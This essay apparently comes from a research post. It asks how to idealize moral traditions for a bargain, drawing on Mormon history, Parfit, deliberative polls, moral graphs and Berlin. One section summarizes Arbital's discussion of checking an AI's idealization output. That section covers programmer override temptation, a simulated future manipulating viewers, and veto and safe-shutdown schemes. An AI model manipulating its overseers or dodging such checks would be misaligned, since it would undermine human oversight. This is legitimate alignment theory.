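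Newman's second and fifth notes give the best case for calling this a development. The principle behind the doctrine of plural marriage was that God guides the church through a living prophet, and Woodruff's reported revelation relied on the same principle. There were also early hints. The Book of Mormon, published in 1830, forbids a man to have more than one wife unless God commands otherwise. Woodruff's counsellor George Q. Cannon cited an earlier revelation in which God excused members from building temples in Missouri after their enemies drove them out.

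The sixth note is harder to satisfy, since the 1904 ruling punishes something the church had once taught as a commandment. The church answers that monogamy is God's standard unless He declares otherwise, so both the command and its withdrawal were right in their time. The breakaway groups could also appeal to continuity of principles. In the 1880s, church leaders had urged members to obey God rather than man, and the Manifesto can easily look like the moment when they stopped. Newman's seventh note does not help much either. The church has lasted and grown, but some breakaway groups have lasted too, and nobody could have used this test in 1890.

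MacIntyre's account gives a less favourable result. The crisis came from outside, and many members thought their tradition was doing well by its own standards. A bishop in Provo believed that persecution was doing more to convince the children that Mormonism was true than anything else could have. The courts did eventually force members to choose between plural marriage and the temples, which they also held sacred, and continuing revelation let them choose in a way that was continuous with their beliefs. But the Manifesto identified no mistake in the earlier teaching. It looks more like adaptation to a stronger opponent than a solution to a problem within Mormonism, though later members may have found better reasons for monogamy.

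In 1880, even a perfect forecast of the next 30 years would not have shown an idealizer what Mormons would believe after reflection, because the forecast would have included the effects of the prosecutions. By 1910, both the main church and the breakaway groups claimed to be the true heirs of the Mormonism of 1880. If the seat belongs to Mormonism, someone has to decide between these claims, and an outsider who does so is ruling on heresy. Nobody has to decide if the shares belong to people, because the organisers can divide the Mormon share in proportion to the number of members on each side. The A group could divide its share the same way if some of its members rejected an improvement that others accepted.

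### Parfit improves Kant

Philosophers sometimes revise a rival tradition on its own terms, as Derek Parfit did with Immanuel Kant's ethics in *On What Matters* (2011). Kant thought people should act only on principles they could will to become universal laws. But a man who benefits from the subordination of women might will that all men treat women as he does, since nobody will treat him that way. Parfit repaired the test by asking what everyone could will. His version, Kantian contractualism, holds that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.

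He then argues that these are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. From an impartial point of view, everyone has the strongest reason to choose those principles. Some people also have personal reasons not to choose them, because the principles would burden them or someone they love. But Parfit thinks these reasons are never strong enough to make choosing the best principles irrational. Any significantly worse principles would fail the test, because some people would not have enough reason to choose them. If this is right, Kantians should accept a form of rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if the rules with the best results forbid it. The New York Review of Books notes that Parfit calls the result "Kantian rule consequentialism".

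Parfit adds a third theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, he argues that the best and most defensible versions of the three theories forbid the same acts. According to Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, Parfit thought the rival theorists had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

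Two of the philosophers who comment in the book objected to this way of treating traditions. Allen Wood, a Kant scholar, rejected Parfit's method of testing principles against intuitions about invented cases, such as runaway trains, and revising the principles until they fit. Wood thinks Kant instead started from a basic value, the worth of every rational being, and worked outwards from that.

Susan Wolf thinks that each of the three traditions contains an important insight that the others lack, and that merging them loses some of this. For example, Kantians care whether people actually consent to what others do to them, while Parfit asks whether they *could* rationally consent. A patient might refuse an operation that she had good enough reasons to accept, but a surgeon who operated anyway would not be respecting her. Wolf suggests that there may be no single theory on which the traditions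 converge. The Great Ideas (2022) reprints a review that sides with her and calls Parfit's reply "much too brief".

Parfit replied on consent that his principle leaves room for the patient's refusal. An act can be wrong because the person did not agree to it, even if she could rationally have agreed. He also said that he was trying to make progress from Kant's ideas, not to interpret them. He thought more was at stake than tidiness, because if the best theories could not be reconciled, that would be a reason to doubt that there are any moral truths. Simon Kirchin later took up Wolf's criticisms and asked Parfit to explain in detail how his remarks about imprecise comparisons answered them. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says he had already made the claims that Kirchin thought he had overlooked. He holds that two things can be only roughly equal, so a small advantage need not make one better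 overall. This allows for some of the looseness that Wolf finds in ethics, but doesn't show that nothing is lost when the theories merge.

If Parfit had idealized the three theories for a bargain, their delegates would have voted together. The delegate for a Kantian like Wood would have argued for the rules with the best results. Whether this delegate still represents Kant's ethics depends on which parts of Kant's view count as principle and which as mere doctrine. Parfit keeps the idea of a law that everyone could will, but Wood thinks Parfit has lost the value that idea was meant to express. People may also suspect that Parfit read his own consequentialism into Kant, and the psychology of projection is relevant to that suspicion.

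### Do reflective people end up in the same place?

Even if Parfit is right, people who accept his combined theory could still disagree about what makes things go best. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would resolve such disagreements. They compare reflection to a walk in which two people set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the two must still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their current agreement on many things is little evidence of where they would end up.

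A footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which includes this essay, puts the idea mathematically. If views wander at random across a plane from a common starting point, their average distance from that point grows with the square root of time, and so does the average distance between two views, which is larger by a factor of √2. This growth is much slower than the comparison with walkers suggests. Two people walking in straight lines at right angles would be 14 metres apart after walking 10 metres each, and about 140 miles apart after walking 100 miles each, which is about 16,000 times as far. If they instead wandered at random for 16,000 times as long, the average distance between them would grow only about 127-fold, from 14 metres to a little over a mile.

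The model also assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in any direction. If some moral arguments are better than others, and people can tell, their paths should bend towards the same place. Such a pull might explain why many societies have given up slavery and accepted democracy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners find it useful to conform. People today also judge the past by the values that history gave them, so they would probably see progress wherever history had led. It also isn't certain that values are converging. MacAskill cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which he has not vetted, that found Western countries and others moving further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce and euthanasia.

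Their second argument is that ethics has many free parameters, questions that someone could answer in countless ways without making a factual or logical mistake. Examples include which pleasures are best, where two utilitarians may disagree, how much beauty is worth compared with happiness, and exactly how quickly additional amounts of the same thing decline in value. Reflection has free parameters too. One person may trust her intuitions about cases and give up any principle that conflicts with them, while another may trust simple principles and learn to ignore the intuitions. People also differ in how far they are willing to move from their starting views. If no moral facts exist to correct them, it is hard to see why they would all choose the same settings.

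One reply appeals to human nature. Everyone is drawn to some experiences and recoils from others, so reflective people might agree to seek more of the first kind. MacAskill answers that people often value experiences they aren't drawn to, such as those outside their comfort zone, and that some people value things others avoid, such as intense exercise or sad films. Shared preferences may be enough for people to agree that agony is bad, but probably not on the best use of a galaxy.

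A better reply starts from people's experience of changing their minds. They can often name the argument that moved them and expect that it would have persuaded their earlier selves, but they seldom expect their earlier selves to win them back. This is some evidence that reflection pulls people toward the same views, at least when they have similar backgrounds, though the pattern could also come from a shared wish to fit in. The pull may be stronger for rules about living together than for ultimate aims, since two peoples who wanted entirely different things would both need rules against theft. A bargain over distant galaxies is mostly about ultimate aims, so agreement would be weakest on the questions that matter most to the bargain.

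If there are moral truths, reflective people are more likely to come to believe the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill still don't expect all of them to act on those beliefs, because the truth may be strange and demanding. Some would believe it without being moved by it, and others would avoid learning it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the common idea that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, because shared human preferences are too weak to produce such precise agreement. Anything strong enough would have to come from the arguments or from the nature of good experiences, so it should affect other minds too.

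### From one seat to a hundred

If everyone in the example would come to agree, counting reflected beliefs would leave a single seat with a weight of 100 and nothing to bargain over. It could also leave 100 seats with a weight of one each, if everyone would diverge. The result of 40, 50 and 10 holds only if people who change their minds adopt exactly A, B or C. People who reflected for centuries might instead reach dozens of versions of each.

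The organisers would then need a rule for how different two views must be to count as separate. Suppose they give a seat only to a view held by at least five people. If the 50 people near B divide into ten versions of five, all ten get seats. If the 40 people near A divide into twenty versions of two, none gets a seat, and two fifths of the group have no delegate. Grouping similar versions would prevent this, but it would require another judgment about which changes leave a view the same.

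Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who would not let reflection change a cherished belief to politicians, who choose like-minded advisers and want their advice on how to put a shared outlook into practice, not on whether it is mistaken. In another of their examples, someone buying their partner a birthday present suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see any justification for favouring their partner over others. Most people in that position would still buy the present.

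Constrained reflection of this kind affects the count. Suppose each group can choose either open reflection for its members or closed reflection, in which nobody can leave the group's view.

| Reflection | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups open | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Only A closed | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Only B closed | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Both groups closed | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Each group gets more weight by closing its members' reflection, whatever the other group does. If both groups care only about their weight, both will close it, and the count returns to the original 60 and 40. In practice individuals would decide this, and many care more about being right than about the size of their group. But the rule would still favour traditions that teach their members not to question them. The organisers could refuse to accept closed reflection and work out where each person would end up if they reflected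 openly. That would overrule believers who hold their faith fixed on purpose, and who have a clearer opinion than most people about how they want to reflect.

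## Who should carry out the idealization?

Before anyone can count people by the views they would reach through open reflection, someone has to do the reflecting or predict its result. This idealizer could be the adherents, their tradition's authorities, a statistician, a panel that judges which values are wiser, or an AI system. Each starts from different information and produces a different kind of result.

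| Idealizer | What goes in | What the idealizer does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherents | Present opinions, briefing papers, experts' answers | Discusses the questions for some days | Each person's revised opinion |
| Councils and scholars | Founding texts, past rulings, advice | Debates and rules by the tradition's own procedures | An official position |
| Statistician | Survey answers about opinions and knowledge | Estimates what everyone would say if well informed | Percentages for and against |
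| Judges of wisdom | Values that participants describe in interviews | Judges which changes of value make a person wiser | A map of values |
| AI system | A model of each adherent | Simulates long reflection many times | A range of predicted beliefs |

### Adherents reflecting together

The best evidence about discussion comes from deliberative polls, in which the organisers survey a random sample of people, have them discuss the issues for a few days, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read briefings that gave the case for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed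 with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaire but did not see the briefings or join the discussions.

Many Republicans and Democrats started at opposite ends of the scale on 26 of the proposals. The share of Republicans who wanted the US to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 percent before the weekend to 34 percent afterwards. Republican support for DACA, which protects people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 percent. The control group's views barely changed. The exceptions included a Green New Deal of major investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, on which the parties stayed almost five points apart on a scale from 0 to 10.

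In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) went back to the same people and gave each a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), based on the 26 divisive proposals.

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
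| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

By July 2020, the participants as a group had largely gone back to their old opinions. They kept their new average only on health care, and there seems to be no lasting effect on opinions when Fishkin and colleagues compare participants with the control group. The researchers don't think this undermines the exercise, because they treat the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh as the public's considered judgment, and expect people to drift back once they return to their usual company and news. This is a good defence of a poll that advises a government once, but a delegate may speak for people for many years, including after they have drifted back. The follow-up can't show whether the September opinions were wiser or just the product of an unusual weekend. A delegate could show people both sets of answers and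 ask which they want it to follow.

The weekend's effect on how people voted may have lasted longer than its effect on their opinions. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Participants had been slightly more liberal and better educated from the start, which probably explains some of the gap. But moderate participants were also more likely to back Biden than a model based on the control group predicted. Fishkin and colleagues think the discussions made people follow politics more closely and take their own opinions more seriously.

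Later polls have moved online. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025) describes a poll on climate policy in which 962 Americans talked in 104 video groups, with an automated moderator that managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Opinions shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many issues Republican support for action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, while Democrats became more willing to build a new generation of nuclear plants. Participants who came to agree more with factual statements about climate change also tended to change their policy views more. This is roughly what we would expect from light idealization, since better-informed people would ask for different policies without needing new values. But participants also became more worried about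 the climate, and the worry may have come from other people in the group as much as from the facts.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, examine whether deliberation changes the order of participants from least to most supportive of a proposal, or just moves everyone in the same direction. They analysed two deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one with 6,342 participants in 32 countries and the other with 1,529 in four countries. A pair of participants keeps its order if the one who supported a proposal more strongly before the discussions still does afterwards. On a typical question in the larger poll, about 62 in 100 randomly chosen pairs kept their order among people who deliberated, compared with 65 in the control group. In the smaller poll, the figures were 66 and 69. (These figures are converted from the study's rank correlations.) The order changed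 more among deliberators than in the control group on 69 of the larger poll's 71 questions, so the effect is very consistent but small.

The control group's figure matters more to an idealizer. People who took no part and answered the same survey twice still swapped places in about a third of pairs. Presumably some had reconsidered, and others had chosen a 6 one month and an 8 the next for no particular reason. A single survey answer is therefore quite an unsteady starting point for an idealizer, as the surveys about the Eucharist also suggested.

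Discussion did not reliably bring people's opinions closer together either. In the larger poll, the spread of opinion among deliberators widened on 28 of the 71 questions, while in the control group it almost always narrowed slightly. In the smaller poll, the spread among deliberators widened on only 4 of 44 questions.

Goyal and colleagues also matched group conversations to members' opinions at a 2021 event with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average rating was one point higher, its members' support rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who said nothing about the proposal, the difference was still 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their statements with examples, but the novelty of what they said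 made no measurable difference. The study can't show that the talk caused the change, because the event had no control group and the briefings may have influenced both the talk and the opinions. If the talk did cause it, what someone concludes depends partly on which group the organisers happen to put them in. Carlsmith had the same worry about the order in which an ideal self learns things.

All these polls tested people's opinions about policies after a few hours or days of discussion. They are good evidence that ordinary people can correct their views in response to facts and objections. They provide very little evidence about deep idealization, because nobody tested whether years of argument changed participants' views on questions such as whether a wild ecosystem matters for its own sake or whether a life of prayer is better than a life of pleasure.

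They also brought together people who disagreed, and adherents of a single view may behave differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other, because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and want to keep up with their friends. Fishkin and colleagues designed their poll to prevent this by balancing the briefings, mixing the groups, and letting people record their final opinions in private. A weekend for environmentalists alone would lack most of these safeguards. The organisers could invite a sheep farmer, a vet who treats wild animals and a critic of conservation, but they would have to decide whose objections deserve a hearing. That decision is harder still for a religious tradition. A secular organiser might think a balanced briefing for Catholics should include the case for atheism, while many Catholics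 would see this as an attempt to convert them.

The format of deliberation matters too. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, which compares 22 citizens' panels, finds that participants reasoned better when the organisers combined early group-building activities with long discussion and kept voting to a minimum. If that is right, a delegate who asks adherents for quick answers to a list of yes-or-no questions is unlikely to get their best thinking.

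### Councils and scholars

Many traditions already have people whose job is to say what the tradition teaches. Their great advantage is that members accept their rulings. When Woodruff told Mormons to obey the marriage laws, a church conference agreed, though a professor giving the same advice would have had no effect. Catholics who mean to be orthodox but are mistaken about the Eucharist would surely want a bishop, rather than a pollster, to correct them. These authorities also know the texts and past disputes well enough to tell which beliefs are central and which came from a mistranslation.

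But they also have an interest in the result. In 1963 Pope John XXIII appointed a commission to study birth control, and his successor, Paul VI, enlarged it to include married couples as well as doctors and theologians. By 1966 most of its members thought the Church could allow contraception. A minority replied that the Church would then have to admit that it had been wrong for decades, and that Protestants who had accepted contraception had been right. Paul VI kept the ban in his encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968), and most American Catholics have ignored it.

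The minority's argument looks like an attempt to protect the Church's reputation, but it also draws on the Catholic belief that God protects the Church from serious error in its teaching. An outsider can't easily say which consideration carried more weight, and the people involved may not have known either. So it is unclear whether a delegate for an idealized Catholicism should follow the commission or the pope. The commission had spent years reflecting, with married people taking part, but only the pope had the authority to decide. A delegate who followed the pope would bargain for a rule that few of the delegate's constituents keep.

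Authorities can also be less faithful to a tradition than its ordinary members. In his 1859 essay *On Consulting the Faithful in Matters of Doctrine*, Newman argued that in the fourth century, when many bishops wavered over whether Christ was fully divine, the doctrine survived mainly because of the laity. He therefore thought that bishops should consult the laity.

Authorities sometimes give more than one answer. In 2006 the committee that rules on Jewish law for the Conservative movement in the United States approved opposing opinions on whether to ordain gay rabbis and let each seminary choose between them. A delegation could likewise divide its seat between opposing answers. Environmentalists and utilitarians have no such committee. If the organisers of a bargain appointed one, its members would have the same interest in the result as a council of bishops, but they would lack the bishops'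 standing.

A bargain would also give those who idealize a view a new temptation to favor their own institutions. If Catholicism's seat is worth a great deal, whoever says what Catholicism requires can decide whether its share goes to seminaries or to hospitals that lay people run. This bias can affect honest people too, such as council members who conclude that the best version of their tradition calls for a larger council.

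### Enlightened preferences

A statistician can estimate what people would want if they knew more without teaching them anything. The political scientist Scott Althaus developed a method for this in the 1990s. The statistician takes a survey that measures both opinions and political knowledge, and estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income, education and so on. The statistician then predicts how everyone would answer if they all had the highest knowledge score. Researchers call the results enlightened preferences.

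Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, perhaps renters and homeowners, and the policy is a new flood barrier.

| | Share poorly informed | Support among them | Share well informed | Support among them | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 34% |
| Homeowners | 50% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 55% |

Actual support in the whole population is 44.5 percent, the average of 34 and 55, so the barrier would lose if put to a vote. The statistician assumes that poorly informed renters would come to think like well-informed renters, and poorly informed homeowners like well-informed homeowners. Support would then be 50 percent among renters and 70 percent among homeowners, or 60 percent overall, and the barrier would win.

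Polling only the well informed would be a mistake. They support the barrier by 64 percent, because 25 of every 35 of them are homeowners. The model corrects for this by weighting each group in proportion to its numbers, so renters are not underrepresented even though few of them follow the news.

The main objection is that well-informed renters may differ from other renters in ways the survey doesn't measure. Some may have learned about flood defences because they live by the river, and would support the barrier even if they knew little. Teaching other renters the same facts would not give them this reason to support it. If information accounts for only half of the difference in support in both groups, informed support would be about 52 percent. If it accounts for less than about 35 percent, there would be no majority. The statistician can't determine the share from the survey alone.

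Experiments can help because researchers can randomly assign who gets the information. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens told some respondents that crime had been falling or that foreign aid took up less than 1 percent of the federal budget. This reduced their support for increasing prison spending or cutting aid. Gilens concluded that specific facts about a policy can matter a great deal even to people who know a lot about politics in general, which a general knowledge score would miss. However, Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only a deliberative poll's briefing materials changed their opinions little or not at all. A striking fact may therefore change someone's mind, while balanced briefing materials may have no effect without discussion. A model that compares well-informed and poorly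 informed people can't separate the effects of information and discussion, because people who know more have usually also talked more.

The objection is even stronger for a moral tradition. In Pew's survey, 28 percent of Catholics knew the Church's teaching on the Eucharist and accepted it, while 22 percent knew it and rejected it. That means 56 percent of the Catholics who knew the teaching accepted it, compared with 31 percent of all Catholics. But many of those who know it probably do so because they go to Mass, and they go to Mass because they already believe. A statistician therefore couldn't infer from these figures that most Catholics would believe the doctrine if they knew about it, since learning what the catechism says would not give the others the same reasons to believe it.

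Enlightened preferences also give a delegate a percentage without any reasons. The model can estimate that support would be 60 percent, but it can't identify which renters would change their minds or supply an argument for persuading them. The method also requires survey data from well-informed people, and nobody is well informed about how to share out distant galaxies.

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* that governments could use these estimates to deal with public ignorance without taking away anyone's vote. In a bargain, the estimates would be most useful as a warning. If a model suggests that informed environmentalists would oppose planting trees on the plain, their delegate has a reason to find out why before paying for the saplings.

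### Asking people which values are wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to idealize values directly. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), with funding from OpenAI, they asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three divisive questions. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion.

A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered to them in such a situation, and kept asking until it could describe a value behind the opinion. Someone who first said that the girl should follow her faith might turn out to care about whether she could talk honestly with people she trusted. The researchers showed participants short stories, written by a language model, in which a person who had followed one value came to follow another. The participants judged whether the person had become wiser.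 When enough of them agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the resulting network a moral graph, and gave the highest rank to the values with the most support through its arrows.

About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. On abortion, values from women who had looked for advice about it themselves tended to rise to the top, though the researchers had not labelled anyone an expert. This bears on Sobel's doubts about whether one person can judge lives that only another has lived, since participants who had never faced the decision seemed able to recognise that those who had faced it knew something they didn't.

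The participants may also have responded to good storytelling. A language model wrote the stories, and a writer can make almost any change of heart look like wisdom. This is part of the wider problem of idealizers who read their own opinions into a view. The participants' approval of the procedure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they gave it just after finishing, when none of them had to live under the winning values.

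It is also hard to decide who should judge. About a fifth of Americans are Catholic, so in a sample of 500 Americans, about 400 non-Catholics would help decide which Catholic values were wiser. That may be reasonable when people are choosing how a chatbot should treat everybody, but a seat in a bargain belongs to the view's adherents, who would have good reason to exclude the other 400. If only Catholics judge, though, the graph leaves out the judgments of people who might see what Catholics have overlooked. The arrows can also form a circle, as they did when the environmentalists voted on three versions of their ethic, and the winner would then depend on how the arrows are counted.

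In the later *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others argue that AI systems and institutions need richer descriptions of what people value than lists of preferences, ones that distinguish lasting values from passing wishes. They propose, among other uses, an AI that negotiates for people and looks for deals that serve their lasting values, which is close to the job of a delegate here. The paper is more a research agenda than a second trial, so the study of 500 Americans remains the main evidence for the moral graph.

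### Simulated reflection

Forethought forecasts that AI could simulate billions of reflections for one person, each covering millions of years, and that these could use different ways of reflecting. AI systems might also reason about ethics better than any human and with fewer of the usual biases.

Simulating a deliberation many times would have one clear advantage over holding a deliberative poll. A poll's organisers put each participant in one discussion group and can't find out what the same person would have concluded in another. A simulation could put the same environmentalist through a thousand groups, with the arguments in a different order each time, and so show her delegate which of her conclusions depended on chance.

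This advantage depends on the simulations being accurate, and current uses of AI in deliberation involve much simpler tasks. The moderator in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* leaves important decisions, such as whether the group has covered the arguments, to a group vote. Goyal and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to rate people's statements. In 150 of 160 comparisons on whether a statement supported a proposal, GPT-4o's rating was at least as close to the consensus of three human raters as a fourth human's rating was. All four humans agreed on only 37.5 percent of the statements. Newer systems can probably read transcripts better, but a good score on transcripts doesn't show that a system can predict what the speaker would think after a thousand years.

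Deliberative polls could partly test whether an AI can predict how people's views change on reflection. Researchers could give the AI each participant's first questionnaire and the briefing materials, and have it predict the final answers. They would need to use polls whose results were not in its training data, and to allow for people who change their answers without any discussion, because no system could predict those changes perfectly. Passing would show that the AI can predict the results of a weekend of deliberation. Nobody can run the same test for a millennium of reflection, and errors too small to notice after three days could grow very large by then.

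Different builders would also produce different reflections. Forethought expects people to rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. If the bishops and the lay members each commissioned their own simulation of Catholicism, the two systems might reach different conclusions, and each side would suspect the other of choosing a builder likely to favor its views.

### Checking the machine without steering it

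Someone therefore has to check the results, and Arbital's entry on CEV explains why this is dangerous. CEV is meant to remove the temptation for programmers to impose their own values on the future. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at the result before putting it into effect, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and tempted to change it. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. The entry describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, the temptation to misuse the power to override. It adds that looking inside the simulation could also be dangerous, since a simulated future might contain things that manipulate the minds of those who see them.

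A Mormon leader in 1880 would have been in the same position as the Greeks. If a simulation had shown him that most later Mormons would disapprove of polygamy, he would probably have decided that the simulation was broken. He couldn't have told a faulty simulation from an accurate one whose result he hated. An idealizer today would have the same problem if a simulation predicted that reflective Catholics would give up the Mass.

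Arbital suggests letting one person look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else. The entry even imagines the judge in a room with explosives that go off if they say no. This prevents the judge from asking for particular changes, but it works much less well if the programmers can revise the system and try again. Suppose each new version has a one in four chance of producing a future that suits the judge's own tastes, and the judge rejects all the others. After ten versions, the judge has about a 94 percent chance of having got such a future (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A judge who can say no often enough is in effect choosing the future, so the organisers would have to limit the number of refusals in advance. Once the limit was reached, they would have to accept the last version whatever it was, or give up.

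The entry describes a more elaborate check against a different danger. Suppose 90 percent of people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The project's supporters would regret having built a machine that gave those people what they want. So the machine would first work out what everyone would want, and then what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions. The contributors' reflective selves could only approve or reject the result for everyone, and would reject it only if they found it intolerable, not because they could get something better. If they rejected it, the machine would remove from the calculation the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to, and the contributors would vote again. If they rejected that result too, the machine would shut down safely.

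Because the contributors are also idealized, the Greeks' present love of battle would not decide the vote. But the same method produces both the result and the voters who check it. If a programming error turns everybody's wishes into a wish for paperclips, the contributors' idealized selves will approve of paperclips. A living judge is more prejudiced but does not share the machine's errors, so a project worried about both prejudice and programming errors needs both the judge and the vote. The vote also gives special power to those who pay. In a bargain between moral views, a foundation that funded the idealization of Catholicism could veto the idealized version.

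For a moral tradition, living adherents are better placed to check the result. Unlike the judge with one button, who never learns why the machine reached its conclusion, they could examine the arguments that moved their simulated selves, as well as the conclusion, and decide whether the arguments persuade them. The organisers might run something like a deliberative poll, in which the AI presents the ten arguments that most often changed simulated environmentalists' minds, and critics answer them. (Whether the adherents should also have to approve the final deal is a question about the rules of the bargain.) An error in the simulation would often show up as an argument that convinces nobody.

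Forethought gives a reason to expect that this would screen out good arguments as well. An argument that someone would accept after millions of years may not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He might eventually see the point if someone taught him to read a modern language and showed him how computers work, but by then he would hardly be a Sumerian priest. Adherents who check each argument for themselves will therefore stop short of where the simulation ended up. How far they get depends on how much time they are willing to spend and how much they trust whoever wrote the arguments.

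## Do idealizers remake a view in their own image?

Adherents have good reason to care who wrote the arguments, because idealizers have opinions of their own. Suppose the organisers of a bargain ask an animal welfare campaigner what environmentalists would believe after long reflection, and she reports that they would care most about the suffering of individual animals. A hunter given the same job reports that they would come to see hunting as the natural way for people to belong to an ecosystem. Both may have worked honestly, and one may even be right, but if the answer always matches the idealizer's own views, nobody learns much about environmentalists. Some readers similarly suspect that Parfit read his own consequentialism into Kant.

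### Berlin's two claims

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin traced how the harmless idea of being one's own master could become an excuse for tyranny. People notice that they sometimes have to master themselves, as when a drinker walks past a bar, and they come to call the part that does the mastering their "real" or "higher" self. Some thinkers then enlarged this self from a person into a tribe, a church, a state, or the whole society of the living, the dead and the unborn. Whoever speaks for the larger self can force its members to do something and tell them that they are only obeying themselves.

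Berlin separates two claims that this way of talking confuses. The first is that I know what is good for someone and he does not. Berlin accepts that this is sometimes true, and that forcing the person may even benefit him. The second is that the person has therefore chosen it, even if he denies it, because his rational self would choose it. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", since it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. Someone who makes only the first claim has to admit that he is overriding another person's wishes, whereas the second claim lets him say that even the people he tortures are free.

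He also remarks that the most a coercer could claim is that people would not resist if they were rational and "as wise as I". The coercer measures other people's wisdom by his own judgement, so it is no surprise that their wiser selves agree with him.

An idealizer can answer Berlin by keeping her own judgement separate from other people's choices. She can report that environmentalists are asking for trees on the plain, and that she thinks they would drop the request if they knew the plain had always been grassland. This is harder when a delegate uses the environmentalists' bargaining weight to pursue the corrected request, because they hold that weight as they are now. The delegate can ask their permission or admit to overriding them, but on Berlin's view cannot override them and deny it.

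The philosopher Charles Taylor gave a deeper reply in 1979, arguing that people can be wrong about their own desires. A man whose terror of public speaking keeps him out of the career he wants may see the fear as an obstacle, and would lose nothing he values if it went away. So taking everything people want at face value does not always respect them. But Taylor also thought that no official body could have a technique for discovering what people truly want, because people differ too much in what fulfils them. His reply is a good defence of a friend who knows the man well and second-guesses his desires, but an idealizer who works for millions of adherents is more like the official body.

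### Purified preferences

Economists face a version of this problem when people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It is hard to justify the difference or to say which figure is the mistake. Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification".

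Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the method assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with complete and consistent preferences that human psychology distorts when the person chooses. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever food a cafeteria displays most prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cream cake and how much healthier the fruit is. But these facts don't determine how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and his own values may not determine it either. He still feels drawn, as Joe does, to whatever is displayed most prominently, and acting on that inclination would not be an error of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the planner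 to uncover.

A planner who needs consistent preferences then has to supply some of them herself. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and compare it to fitting real workers into a model where each has one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist makes a more or less arbitrary choice about where they live. This does no harm unless she claims to have discovered where they truly live. Thoma (2020), reviewing Sugden's later book, calls the critique powerful.

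Hausman replied that one can purify a preference without believing in an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, goes on one occasionally and regrets it every time. Her concern and regret are evidence that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues doubted that this example works without an inner agent, though in their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, they acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a more general defence, on which a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent, however her mind actually works. This avoids the inner agent, but there is usually more than one way to become consistent. The woman could give up the binges or care less about her health.

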